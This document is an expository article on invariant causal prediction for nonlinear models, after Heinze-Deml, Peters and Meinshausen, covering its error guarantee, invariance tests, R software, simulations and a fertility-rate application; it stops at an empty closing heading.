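# Invariant causal prediction for nonlinear models: the method of Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen

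## What the method assumes and what it guarantees

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a chosen variable, the target, from data collected in several settings. It builds on an old idea from econometrics that the relation between an outcome and the variables that produce it should stay the same when other parts of the system change, whereas a mere correlation may shift or vanish. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a procedure with an error guarantee, mostly for linear relations. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2018) extended the procedure to nonlinear ones.

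Both papers address the same problem: a model can predict well and still be wrong about the effect of an intervention. For example, infant mortality predicts a country's fertility rate, but this does not show whether a health programme that saved infants would also lower fertility. A randomised experiment would answer the question, but nobody can run one on whole countries. ICP uses the differences between existing settings as a partial substitute for such an experiment.

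### Structural causal models and environments

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, each of which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and some random noise. Suppose an agronomist records irrigation (X₁), crop yield (Y) and farm income (X₂) on many farms in two regions. A model of the farms might be:

- X₁ ← a(E) + η₁
- Y ← f(X₁) + ε
- X₂ ← c(E) · Y + η₂

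The arrows mean that the right-hand side determines the left. E is the region, a(E) is the usual amount of irrigation there, and c(E) is the local crop price. The noise terms η₁, ε and η₂ are independent. An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. If a government fixed irrigation at 5 units everywhere, the first equation would become X₁ ← 5, and the equation for yield would still hold.

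The region acts like several uncontrolled interventions on irrigation and income. Such a variable is called an environment. It may change the predictors, but it must not appear in the equation for the target. The investigator doesn't need to know which predictors it changes, or how.

A set S of predictors is invariant if cases with the same values of those predictors have the same distribution of the target Y in every environment. The target is then independent of the environment given S, written Y ⊥ E | X_S. On the farms, overall yields differ between the regions because irrigation does, so the empty set is not invariant. Among farms with equal irrigation, yields have the same distribution in both regions, so {X₁} is invariant. Among farms with equal income, the distributions differ because a farm in the region with low prices needs a bigger harvest to earn the same money. They still differ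 when irrigation is also equal, so neither {X₂} nor {X₁, X₂} is invariant.

Let S* be the set of direct causes, or causal parents, of Y among the measured predictors, so that Y ← f(X_S*) + ε. The causal parents pass because the distribution of Y given them is the same in every environment. When the parents take the value x, Y equals f(x) + ε, where f is the same in every environment and the noise ε is independent of both the parents and the environment.

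### The procedure and its guarantee

Heinze-Deml and colleagues take Y ⊥ E | X_S as a null hypothesis, H₀,S, for each candidate set S. The procedure then has two steps:

1. Test H₀,S at a chosen level α, say 0.05, for every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set. The accepted sets are those that the test does not reject.
2. Return the variables that belong to every accepted set. If the test rejects all the sets, return the empty set.

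The original linear version tests only whether a linear regression on S has the same coefficients and residual variance in each environment. Two environments whose noise differed only in skewness, for example, would pass that test even though the target still depends on the environment given S.

The guarantee takes a few lines to derive. S* satisfies its null hypothesis, so a test with the correct level accepts it with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that happens, S* is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its members lacks. Writing Ŝ for the output:

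P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α

So the family-wise error rate, the probability that the output contains at least one variable that is not a causal parent, is at most α. With ten predictors, the method runs 1,024 tests, but the guarantee needs no correction for multiple testing because it depends only on the test of the true set of causal parents. Accepting other sets by mistake can only remove variables from the output, so it does not affect the guarantee.

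A weakness of the guarantee is that an empty output always satisfies it. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set is trivially invariant and the method identifies no causal parents. Adding environments can enlarge the set of parents that a perfect test could identify, but cannot shrink it. The guarantee also requires the invariance test to have its nominal level, and for nonlinear relations no useful test has that level for every distribution.

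The accepted sets can also be used to infer how strongly the causes act. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compute a confidence band for the regression function of each accepted set and take the union of the bands. The union covers the true f with probability at least 1 − 2α, because the test rejects S* with probability at most α and the band for S* fails to cover f with probability at most α.

### The assumptions, and what a missing variable does

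By definition, an environment is neither a direct cause of the target nor one of its descendants, which are the variables the target affects directly or through other variables. On the farms, region would fail this condition if soils differed between regions and the agronomist had not measured soil. Splitting the farms by income would also fail, because yield affects income. Economists place a similar condition on an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that affects an outcome only through the factor under study. But they usually know the causal graph already and want to estimate the size of an effect, whereas ICP starts without the graph.

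The model must also be free of cycles, so yield may not feed back into irrigation. Its noise terms must be jointly independent, which rules out hidden common causes (unmeasured variables that influence both the target and a predictor). A hidden cause of the target alone is less serious. Peters and colleagues show for linear models that it can be treated as part of the noise, provided that the environments do not affect it and it has no connection to the target's observed parents.

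Heinze-Deml and colleagues concede that the assumption of no hidden variables is debatable for their own fertility data. The effect of a hidden variable depends on its place in the causal structure. If soil is unmeasured and differs between regions, no set of measured predictors makes yields comparable across regions, so a powerful enough test rejects every set and the output is empty, which is uninformative but not false.

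Even when an invariant set exists, the method can return a variable that is not a direct cause of Y. Suppose the environment shifts X₁, X₁ raises X₂, X₂ affects Y, and a hidden variable H raises both X₂ and Y. X₂ is the only observed parent of Y, but {X₂} is not invariant. Among cases with the same X₂, those with a high X₁ tend to have a low H, and H affects Y, so Y still depends on the environment given X₂. The sets {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are both invariant, so the method returns X₁, which is only an indirect cause of Y.

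Peters and colleagues describe this pattern and prove that the resulting error is limited. If the data contain no exact accidental cancellations, a condition known as faithfulness, the variables common to all invariant sets are direct or indirect causes of the target, never its effects. But the proof assumes that the tests make no errors. When no invariant set exists and the sample is small, the test may wrongly accept a single set, and the method then returns that whole set, including any effects of the target. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) characterises the graphs in which the target remains invariant given its observed parents even though other parents are unobserved, and develops a test for Gaussian targets.

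### How a linear test can go wrong

If the true relations are curved and the test allows only straight lines, S* itself may fail the test, and the guarantee collapses. Heinze-Deml and colleagues construct an example in which the output then contains an effect of the target:

- X₁ ← E + η₁
- Y ← X₁ + 0.5X₁² + η_Y
- X₂ ← 0.5X₁² − X₁ + Y + η₂

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 0.5. X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. A linear regression of Y on X₁ leaves part of the squared term in the residuals, so their distribution changes as the environment shifts X₁. Given enough data, the linear test rejects {X₁}.

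Now add X₂ to the regression. For a known X₁ there are two sources of information about Y. Its own equation puts it at X₁ + 0.5X₁², give or take η_Y. The equation for X₂, rearranged, puts it at X₂ − 0.5X₁² + X₁, give or take η₂. Both errors are Gaussian with the same variance, so the best estimate is the plain average of the two, and in the average the squares cancel:

mean of Y given X₁ and X₂ = ½(X₁ + 0.5X₁²) + ½(X₂ − 0.5X₁² + X₁) = X₁ + 0.5X₂

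This is exactly linear, and the residual, ½(η_Y − η₂), is independent of X₁, X₂ and the environment. {X₁, X₂} is therefore the only set that the linear test accepts, so linear ICP returns both variables, even though X₂ is an effect of Y. A test that allows for curvature accepts both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and their intersection is the correct answer, {X₁}.

The squares cancel only if the coefficients are fine-tuned, as Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out, so the example proves that the failure is possible but not that it is frequent. In their other, milder example, the target Y is the difference of two squares, X₂² − X₃², plus noise, and X₂ and X₃ are square roots of noisy multiples of X₁. Squaring undoes the roots, so Y is linear in X₁, and linear ICP returns X₁, an indirect cause, instead of the two parents.

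### Defining sets

Even with a suitable test, the intersection discards information when predictors can substitute for one another. Suppose the test accepts only {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The output is then {3}, even though either variable 1 or variable 2 must also be a parent if S* is among the accepted sets.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues recover this with defining sets, which they take from the theory of multiple testing. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set, and would lose this property if any of its variables were removed. In the toy case, {3} and {1, 2} are defining sets. The set {1, 3} is not, because {3} alone overlaps every accepted set. With probability at least 1 − α, every defining set contains at least one causal parent, because the test accepts S* with that probability and each defining set overlaps every accepted set.

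Defining sets are most useful when the intersection of the accepted sets is empty, as it was in the fertility data, where infant mortality and under-five mortality could replace each other. They don't help if the test accepts the empty set, since no set can share a member with it. *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) goes further by giving a lower bound on the number of true causes in every set of predictors, with all the bounds holding simultaneously. In one simulation with ten predictors, the bound for the full set averaged 3.24.

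### What the environments must do

The guarantee does not establish when the output contains every parent. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, addresses this question by describing all the invariant sets. If the data include another variable that is not a descendant of Y, the parents plus that variable also form an invariant set, because the variable adds no information about Y once the parents are known. Patel proves that under two conditions the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendant of Y. The parents are then the unique minimal invariant set, so the intersection of all invariant sets equals S*.

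Patel calls the conditions parent activation and descendant activation. Parent activation means that every invariant set contains all the target's parents, and descendant activation means that no invariant set contains a descendant of the target. Only parent activation matters for ICP's output. If it holds and the parents themselves form an invariant set, the intersection of all invariant sets is S*, even if some of them contain descendants. In the curved example above, no environment changes the equation for X₂, so {X₁, X₂} is invariant even though X₂ is an effect of the target, and the intersection with {X₁} removes X₂. Descendant activation matters to someone who wants to use one of the larger invariant sets, for example for prediction. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives a similar pair of conditions and adds a third to exclude the case where spurious predictors exactly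 compensate for omitted ones.

Parent activation requires more than environments that differ. It holds if, for each parent, some environment shifts that parent's distribution given the other parents, and the shifts do not cancel out. Peters and colleagues give an example where they do cancel. Let Y = X₂ + X₃ + ε and X₃ = −X₂ + η₃, where X₂ and η₃ have the same distribution around zero. Without intervention, Y equals η₃ + ε. Setting X₂ to 0 leaves this unchanged, and setting X₃ to 0 makes Y equal X₂ + ε, which has the same distribution. The empty set is therefore still invariant after interventions on both parents, so ICP identifies neither parent.

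Saturation can have a similar effect. If f levels off, a large shift in one parent may push the target onto the flat part of the curve, where the other parents no longer affect it. In simulations where Patel weakened and then removed parent activation, the average overlap between the output and the true parents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.41 to 0.15 to 0.03. The outputs became nearly empty rather than filling with wrong variables. Very strong shifts are also a problem because two environments can't be compared if they have no predictor values in common.

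However, an investigator does not always need a separate intervention for each parent. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that intervening on every predictor in turn is sufficient to reveal all the parents. They also prove that, barring coincidental coefficients, one intervention can be enough if it is on a parent that every other parent directly affects.

### Choosing the experiments

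An investigator who can intervene can choose the most informative interventions. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) run ICP in rounds. Each round intervenes on one variable, adds the new data as a further environment and retests only the sets not rejected in the previous round, because adding environments cannot make a non-invariant set invariant. Testing at level α/T in each of T rounds preserves the overall guarantee of 1 − α.

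Under an assumption akin to faithfulness, a direct intervention on a parent forces that parent into every invariant set and so, with perfect tests, into the output. The difficulty is to hit the parents without knowing which variables they are. Gamella and Heinze-Deml propose rules for narrowing the choice, which an investigator can also combine:

- The Markov rule picks only from an estimate of the target's Markov blanket, the smallest group of variables that makes all the others redundant for predicting it. The blanket contains the parents.
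- The empty-set rule compares the target's distribution with and without the latest intervention. If it has not changed, the variable is not a cause, direct or indirect, and the rule drops it from future rounds.
- The ratio rule skips, for one round, any variable that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets, since every direct or indirect cause appears in at least half of the invariant ones.

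On 300 simulated linear models with 12 variables each, the empty-set rule did well across sample sizes. The Markov rule improved quickly at first but then often stopped improving, because if the estimated blanket misses a parent, the experimenter never intervenes on that parent. With no limit on the number of experiments, choosing at random was the most robust policy, as estimation errors hardly affect it. Gamella and Heinze-Deml also compared their method with ABCD, a Bayesian strategy for selecting experiments. ABCD came closer to the true parents in the first few rounds, but its false positives persisted. Active ICP often returned the empty set early on, but it stayed within its error rate throughout and approached full recovery within 50 interventions. All these experiments used linear models, and Gamella and Heinze-Deml left open how much the same rules would add to the power of nonlinear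 ICP.

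## Choosing a test and running the software

ICP's guarantee depends on the invariance test's false rejection rate, but no useful test can keep that rate at or below a chosen level α for every distribution. Shah and Peters (2019) prove this for continuous predictors in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test keeps the rate at or below α for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it also rejects with probability at most α when the hypothesis is false, whatever the sample size.

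Testing is difficult because no two farms have exactly the same irrigation. A test has to compare farms whose irrigation is nearly equal and assume that nothing important changes over the gap. If yield and region both changed sharply enough with irrigation within that gap, the data would look just as if region affected yield directly. A test that must allow for every such case can hardly ever reject independence. This result also holds for categorical environments, but only when the conditioning variable is continuous. With only two levels of irrigation, an investigator could test for independence within each level and combine the results. Testing the empty set is also unproblematic, because shuffling the region labels shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

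Choosing a test therefore means choosing an assumption about how the target depends on the predictors. Shah and Peters argue that this assumption should be easy to judge, and propose the generalised covariance measure for this reason. Applied to ICP, the test regresses the target and the environment separately on X_S, multiplies the two residuals for each case, and rejects the set if the average product is too far from zero. Under mild conditions, the test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size, so each regression can converge fairly slowly. The investigator only has to solve the familiar problem of picking a regression method that suits the data. However, the test detects only dependence that appears as a covariance, so it misses an environment that changes only the spread of the noise. The R package *GeneralisedCovarianceMeasure*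 implements the test and is available on CRAN, the public archive of R packages.

### The six tests

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests, all of which assume that the target depends on the predictors in some reasonably simple way.

The kernel conditional independence test uses a large family of nonlinear transformations of the variables. It removes the parts of the target and the environment that a kernel regression on X_S can predict, then measures the association between the residuals. It doesn't require additive noise, but its guarantee is weak. For any single distribution, the error rate approaches α as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough to bring it close to α for all distributions.

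The residual prediction test regresses the target on fixed transformations of X_S, such as polynomials, or on randomly generated ones if the investigator does not know a suitable form. It rescales the residuals to remove the effect of the unknown noise variance. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts the residuals and their absolute values from X_S and the environment. The test compares the accuracy of these predictions with that obtained on simulated noise. It assumes additive noise with a known type of distribution, usually Gaussian. It also needs transformations that fit well, because any curvature they miss stays in the residuals and can make the test reject an invariant set.

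Two other tests compare predictions on held-out data. Invariant environment prediction trains one random forest to predict the environment from X_S and the target, and another to predict it from X_S and a shuffled copy of the target, so that both have the same number of inputs. If the real target improves the prediction, it carries information about the environment beyond X_S, and the test rejects the set. Invariant target prediction predicts the target from X_S with and without the environment as an extra input, and rejects the set if the environment improves the prediction. Both tests assume that the fitted models are close to the best possible ones.

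Invariant target prediction cannot detect a change that does not affect the target's average. Heinze-Deml and colleagues illustrate this with the model Y ← X² + E · η, where X, E and η are independent and η has mean zero. The best prediction of Y is X² in every environment, so knowing E does not improve it. The test therefore accepts {X}, even though {X} is not invariant because the spread of Y depends on E.

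The invariant residual distribution test is the software's default. It works as follows:

1. Pool the data from all environments and fit one nonlinear regression of the target on X_S.
2. Compute the residuals and group them by environment.
3. Compare each environment's residuals with those of all the other environments together. With only two environments, one comparison is enough.
4. Multiply the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, and reject the set if the result is below α.

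The default test in step 3 combines a Wilcoxon test for differences in level with a single Levene test for differences in spread across all environments, and doubles the smaller of the two p-values. This combination can miss a difference in shape alone, such as skewness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is also available, is sensitive to any difference between two distributions. The regression is either a random forest or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one smooth curve per predictor and so cannot represent interactions between predictors.

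This test assumes additive noise with the same spread at all values of the predictors. Suppose yields vary more on heavily irrigated farms, and one of two regions has more of these farms. The residuals then have a wider spread in that region, and the test may reject the true parents even though the relation between irrigation and yield is the same in both regions.

Pooling can also hide a change in the relation between X and Y. In another example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, Y has slope 2 in X in one environment and slope −1 in the other. With equal sample sizes and X distributed symmetrically around zero, the pooled regression has slope 0.5, which leaves residuals of 1.5X plus noise in one environment and −1.5X plus noise in the other. If the noise has the same distribution in both, so do the residuals, and the test accepts {X}. (The published version multiplies the noise in the second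 environment by 0.3. With equal sample sizes, the residual variances would then differ, so the example works only without this factor.) Checking for correlation between the residuals and X within each environment would reveal the problem.

*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example where this weakness makes ICP miss the right answer. X₁ is the only parent of Y, and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. Between the two environments, the variance of X₁ rises from 1 to 4, while the variance of the copying noise falls from 4 to 1. The slope of Y on X₂ is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, but the pooled residuals have the same distribution in both. The test therefore accepts {X₂} as well as {X₁}, and the intersection of the accepted sets is empty.

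Invariant conditional quantile prediction, the sixth test, allows the spread of the noise to vary with the predictors. It pools the data and uses a random forest to estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the target given X_S. It then checks whether the share of cases above each estimated percentile is the same in every environment. It detects most changes in spread, although Heinze-Deml and colleagues note that the shares could in principle stay equal if the noise level depends on both the environment and the parents. The test would also miss the opposite slopes described above, because the excess of cases above a percentile at high values of X cancels the deficit at low values.

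The residual distribution and quantile tests need a categorical environment variable, such as continent. The other four tests also accept a continuous one, such as date. Based on their simulations, Heinze-Deml and colleagues recommend the residual distribution test with a GAM and the default comparisons for categorical environments, and suggest residual prediction with random transformations for continuous ones.

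They still prefer linear ICP when there are strong reasons to believe the relations are linear, because they expect it to have more power. An investigator who is unsure can run the linear version first, then the nonlinear one if the linear test rejects every set, using α/2 for each. This procedure can still fail. In the curved example of the previous section, the linear test accepts a set that contains an effect of the target, so the investigator would never run the nonlinear version.

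### The R packages

Heinze-Deml and Peters (2017) released the procedure as the R package nonlinearICP. The tests are in a companion package, CondIndTests, which Heinze-Deml, Peters and Munk (2019) document in *Nonlinear Conditional Independence Tests*. The main function of nonlinearICP requires a table of predictors, the values of the target, and an environment label for each observation. By default, it runs the residual distribution test at level 0.05. It returns the estimated parents, the accepted and rejected sets with their p-values, and the defining sets.

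Users can supply their own test as a function that takes the target, the environment, the predictors, the level and a switch for progress messages, in that order. The generalised covariance measure could be added this way. CondIndTests also has a general function for testing conditional independence outside ICP, which uses the kernel test by default. This version of the kernel test has an option for tuning by Gaussian process regression, which the version used in the 2018 simulations lacks.

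By default, the source code, *Nonlinear Invariant Causal Prediction*, starts with the empty set and skips later sets that cannot change the output or the defining sets. The list of accepted sets may therefore be incomplete, and the set of true parents may be among those skipped. This does not affect the estimated parents, but the confidence bands described earlier need every accepted set. Setting the option `stopIfEmpty` to FALSE makes the function test all subsets.

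The user must also leave out any environment in which someone intervened on the target. Such an intervention changes the target's equation, so the true parents are no longer an invariant set and the guarantee fails. The example data in the manual by Heinze-Deml and colleagues have three variables and six environments, with a table showing which variables were intervened on in each environment. The example code takes the second variable as the target and first removes the environments with interventions on it. Finding the parents of each variable in turn therefore requires a different selection of environments each time.

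nonlinearICP was last updated in July 2017 and CondIndTests in November 2019, which is also when Heinze-Deml and colleagues last updated their shared code. In May 2026, nonlinearICP still passed automated checks on current versions of R for Linux, macOS and Windows.

### The cost of testing every subset

With p predictors there are 2^p subsets to test, and each test fits at least one regression. Nine predictors give 512 subsets, and twenty give more than a million. To save time, the package can first test each set on a tenth of the data and move to larger samples only if the set is not rejected, correcting for the repeated tests. It can also limit the size of the sets, which is safe only if the target has no more parents than the limit.

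The user can also select predictors in advance. The supplied function ranks them by their importance in a random forest and by default keeps about √p of the p predictors, so three out of nine. The manual warns that this step may exclude causal parents. This can happen when a strong effect of the target ranks above a weak cause. If a parent is excluded, the method never tests the true set, and the guarantee fails.

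Zhang and colleagues avoid searching through every set. They define a score for a set by how much its regression coefficients and mean squared error differ between environments, so an invariant set scores zero. For each variable, they look for the lowest score among the sets that exclude it. If this score is clearly above zero, every invariant set must contain the variable, which is therefore a parent. To speed up the search, they let a variable be partly in a set. This gives a lower bound on the scores of a whole group of sets, and the algorithm discards the group if the bound is higher than the lowest score found so far. They use a bootstrap to simulate how much the lowest score varies by chance, which lets them control the rate of false discoveries in large samples. The method is designed for linear models, but they also describe an extension to sums of nonlinear curves.

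Bayesian methods can handle far more variables. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) approximate the probability that each variable belongs to the invariant set, and apply their method to gene data with 6,169 variables. But Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods may include non-causal variables when the environments are too similar, whereas ICP tends to return fewer variables in that case.

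### An example with three variables

Heinze-Deml and colleagues apply all their tests to one simulated sample from the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃. The target is X₂, so the correct answer is {X₁}. There are six environments. One shifts X₁, three shift X₃, one shifts both, and one leaves the system alone. Of the four candidate sets, only {X₁} is invariant. The six tests with their different regressions and comparisons make fifteen variants, and at α = 0.05 they gave these results:

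| Accepted sets | Test variants | Output |
|---|---|---|
| {X₁} | Residual distribution (random forest, Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | {X₁} |
| {X₁}, {X₁, X₃} | Kernel; residual prediction (two variants with random transformations); residual distribution (both GAM variants); quantile prediction | {X₁} |
| none | Residual prediction (two polynomial variants); target prediction (random forest, F-test); residual distribution (random forest, Levene and Wilcoxon) | empty |
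| {X₁}, {X₃}, {X₁, X₃} | Environment prediction | empty |
| ∅, {X₁}, {X₁, X₃} | Target prediction (GAM, F-test) | empty |
| all four | Target prediction (GAM, Wilcoxon) | empty |
| ∅, {X₁, X₃} | Target prediction (random forest, Wilcoxon) | empty |

Seven variants found the right answer, but only one of them accepted exactly the right sets. The other six also accepted {X₁, X₃}, which is not invariant because some environments shift X₃ directly. This mistake did not change the output, because the intersection of {X₁} and {X₁, X₃} is still {X₁}. If the test had also rejected {X₁}, the output would have included X₃, an effect of the target.

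The eight empty outputs have two causes. Four variants rejected every set, including the true one, and the other four accepted so many sets that no variable was common to all of them. The list of accepted sets shows which case applies. If the list is empty, an assumption has probably failed. The test may not suit the data, a relevant variable may be missing, or an environment may act on the target. If the list is long, the test lacks power, and more data or stronger differences between environments may help. Defining sets can also recover some information in this second case. For environment prediction, the defining set is {X₁, X₃}, which contains the true parent. The three target prediction variants that accepted too many sets have no defining set, because they also accepted the empty set. One sample is not enough to rank the tests, but it shows how much the result can depend on the choice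 of test.

### Binary, count and survival targets

The default test needs a target of the form f(X_S*) + ε, which excludes yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, extend ICP to such targets with a method called TRAMICP. It uses transformation models, which describe the probability that the target is at most y as

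P(Y ≤ y | x) = F(h(y) − f(x))

Here F is a fixed distribution function, h is an increasing function estimated from the data, and f is the combined effect of the predictors. Logistic regression and the Cox model for survival times are special cases.

The main invariance test adapts the generalised covariance measure. For each set of predictors, it fits the transformation model and computes a score residual for every case. For a binary target, this is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability of a 1. The test then predicts the environment from the same predictors, usually with a random forest, and checks whether the errors in that prediction are correlated with the score residuals. Score residuals can also be computed for censored cases, such as patients who were still alive at last contact.

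Kook and colleagues prove that the error rate of this test approaches α uniformly over all the null distributions they consider. In large samples, ICP with this test therefore has a probability of about 1 − α or more of returning only causal parents. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the proof assumes that the transformation model is correct for the target given its parents and that both regressions are accurate enough. In simulations with logistic, Cox and other survival models, the test's error rate stayed at the intended level, and its power was at least as high as that of ICP with a nonparametric test. A second test, which checks directly whether the environment has an effect in the fitted model, also had high power, but it rejected true parents too often when the model omitted even a mild nonlinear effect.

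Kook and colleagues applied TRAMICP to about 9,000 critically ill hospital patients, 68% of whom died during a follow-up of up to five and a half years. The target was survival time, and the environment was the number of other illnesses a patient had. Both tests returned age and cancer out of eight predictors. The p-value for a predictor is the highest p-value of any set that leaves it out. With the covariance test, it was below 0.001 for cancer and 0.003 for age, but at least 0.157 for each of the others. Cancer remained in the output when Kook and colleagues included age, dementia and diabetes in every set as known causes, which reduces the number of sets from 256 to 32.

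The choice of environment is debatable because other illnesses can themselves be fatal. Kook and colleagues answer that no set would then be invariant, so the output would be empty. But this requires faithfulness and a test powerful enough to reject every set. They also report that when they tried the method on roughly ten real data sets, the output was often empty because the method accepted either every set or none.

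## How well it finds causes in simulations and in fertility data

In most real data sets nobody knows the true parents, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues first tried their six tests on simulated data. Every simulation used the same causal graph with six variables. Variables 1 and 5 have no parents. Variable 1 affects variable 2, variables 1 and 2 both affect variable 3, and variable 3 affects variable 4. Variable 6 has three parents, including variables 3 and 5.

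Most other features of the simulations varied at random. Each run had between 100 and 5,000 observations, and any of the six variables could be the target. The effects followed straight lines, lines cut off at zero, square roots or sine waves, and the effects of several parents were either added or multiplied. The noise ranged from nearly Gaussian to very heavy-tailed. One of the three environments had no interventions. In the other two, the interventions acted on either every variable except the target, or only one of its causes and one of its effects.

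The simulations consisted of 27,478 runs across 1,240 settings. Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied 22 methods to each run, including the fifteen test variants from the three-variable example, linear ICP and several established algorithms for learning causal graphs.

### Error rates and power

All six tests kept the family-wise error rate close to or below the nominal 5%. Linear ICP did too, and it mostly returned the empty set. Wrongly assuming linearity therefore usually reduced its power and rarely produced false causes, unlike in the fine-tuned example with the squared term. The graph-learning algorithms had error rates well above 5%, although some found more of the true parents for certain targets.

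Heinze-Deml and colleagues measured power by the Jaccard similarity, which is the size of the overlap between the output and the true parents divided by the size of their union, or 1 if both are empty. The average was about 0.4 for most methods. This overstates how well they find parents, because two of the six targets have none, and an empty output scores 1 on those. One comparison method ignores the data and returns the empty set with probability 95% and one variable chosen at random otherwise. It scores 0.95 on the two targets without parents and 0.01 on each of the other four, so it averages about 0.32.

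For variable 4, which has one parent, the average similarity reached about a third, so even the best methods found that parent in only about one run in three. For variable 6, which has three parents, the average reached only about a tenth. Often a subset of the parents was enough to pass the test. For example, if no environment changes variable 5, its influence on variable 6 looks like noise, and a set without variable 5 can be invariant.

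The causes of variable 3 were hard to find for another reason. When all effects are linear, the direct effect of variable 1 on variable 3 exactly cancels its indirect effect through variable 2. Intervening on variable 1 alone then leaves the distribution of variable 3 unchanged, so the test accepts the empty set and the method returns no causes.

For variable 4, power fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000 observations. The regression inside each test never fits the true curve perfectly, and the misfit can differ between environments. A difference hidden by noise in a small sample becomes statistically significant in a large one, and the test then rejects the true parents.

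Intervening on every variable except the target did not give the most power. Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest that the two environments with interventions were too similar, since they differed only in the strength of the interventions. Sine waves were the hardest of the four curves, and power was often lower when the parents' effects were multiplied together.

### Why a low error rate can mislead

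The family-wise error rate measures errors in ICP's output, not the accuracy of the test inside it. ICP can avoid naming a false cause even when the test wrongly rejects the set of true parents. If the test also rejects every other set, the output is empty. If it accepts several wrong sets, perhaps including the empty set, their intersection may still contain only true parents. Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can cancel, so their tests may have rejected the set of true parents in more than 5% of runs.

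Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen recommend the residual distribution test with an additive model because it was the best or nearly the best test for each of the four targets with parents. However, the simulations suit this test because the noise was always additive and had the same spread at all values of the parents, as the test assumes. In about half of the runs, the parents' effects were additive too.

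Patel measured how often a test rejects the true parents, a measure in which errors cannot cancel. The data had ten predictors, 2,000 observations and five environments, one of them without interventions. In the others, an intervention moved a predictor's mean by two units and increased its noise. The noise in the target had a standard deviation of only 0.5. The target depended on its parents through a straight line, a rising curve without a ceiling, or a curve that levels off.

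| Test design in Patel's experiment | True parents rejected: line | Rising curve | Levelling curve | Parents plus an effect rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with similar predicted targets | 49% | 50% | 24% | 81% |
| Generalised covariance measure | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Flexible regression, no groups | 6% | 2% | 16% | 86% |
| Flexible regression, groups with similar predictors | 7% | 6% | 9% | 28% |

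The first three columns of results should be 5%, and the last should be as high as possible. The first design predicts the target from the pooled data, groups cases with similar predictions, and compares the residuals of different environments within each group. Two cases can have the same prediction but very different predictor values, so the environments remain unbalanced within a group, and errors in the fitted curve look like differences between environments.

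The generalised covariance measure also requires predicting the environment from the predictors. After strong interventions, the predictors almost identify which environment a case came from, and Patel attributes the test's failure to this lack of overlap between environments. But excessive smoothing seems to have caused much of the problem, because weakening the regression's smoothing penalty reduced the error rate from 100% to 13%.

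The fourth design, which Patel adopts, fits a flexible regression, groups cases with similar predictors, and shuffles the environment labels within each group to obtain a p-value. Its error rate is much closer to 5%, but it usually fails to reject a set made up of the target's parents and one of its effects.

These results do not contradict the 2018 simulations. Neither of the two failed designs was among the six tests of Heinze-Deml and colleagues, whose simulations also used three environments instead of five and included many weak interventions. The two experiments also measure different errors. In Patel's data, the generalised covariance measure rejected almost everything, so ICP with this test would nearly always have returned the empty set, giving it a very low family-wise error rate.

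But errors did not always cancel in a further experiment with 1,000 predictors, which Patel reduced to ten candidates before running ICP with the adopted test. With 1,000 observations, the output contained 0.38 false causes on average over eight runs, and with 2,000 observations it contained none. Patel's findings fit the remark by Kook and colleagues that nonparametric versions of ICP often have low power or poor error control.

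### Which variables affect fertility?

Heinze-Deml and colleagues then applied the method to national fertility rates from the United Nations. They took the idea from an earlier study by Adrian Raftery and co-authors, which compared economic growth and new ideas about family life as explanations for Iran's fall in fertility. Economic growth took off in 1955 and fertility was already falling by 1959, but the new ideas spread mostly after 1967. The timing favoured the economic explanation, and Raftery and co-authors attributed at least a quarter of the decline to lower child mortality. Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared continents instead of time periods, because a causal model of fertility should work on every continent.

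Their target is the total fertility rate, roughly the number of births per woman, in a given country and year. The nine predictors are infant mortality, under-five mortality, education spending, exports, imports, GDP per capita, GDP growth, the female share in primary education and the urban share of the population. The environments are Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, South America and Oceania. Using quantile prediction at α = 0.1, they report three accepted sets:

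- {under-five mortality}
- {infant mortality, imports, urban population}
- {infant mortality, education spending, exports, GDP per capita}

The first set shares no variables with the other two, so the intersection is empty and ICP identifies no causal parent. But the defining sets, the minimal sets that overlap every accepted set, are still informative. Each must contain under-five mortality, the only member of the first set, and overlap the other two sets. Infant mortality belongs to both, which gives {under-five mortality, infant mortality}. Without infant mortality, a defining set needs one of the two remaining variables from the second set and one of the three from the third. That gives 2 × 3 = 6 more, such as {under-five mortality, imports, GDP per capita}, and seven in total.

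The most useful result is that at least one of the two mortality rates is a causal parent of fertility, with at least 90% confidence if the assumptions hold. The two rates are too highly correlated to determine from the data whether both are causal parents or, if only one is, which one.

The published list probably contains only the smallest accepted sets, since no listed set contains another. Any larger ones could widen the confidence bands.

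### The estimated effect of child mortality

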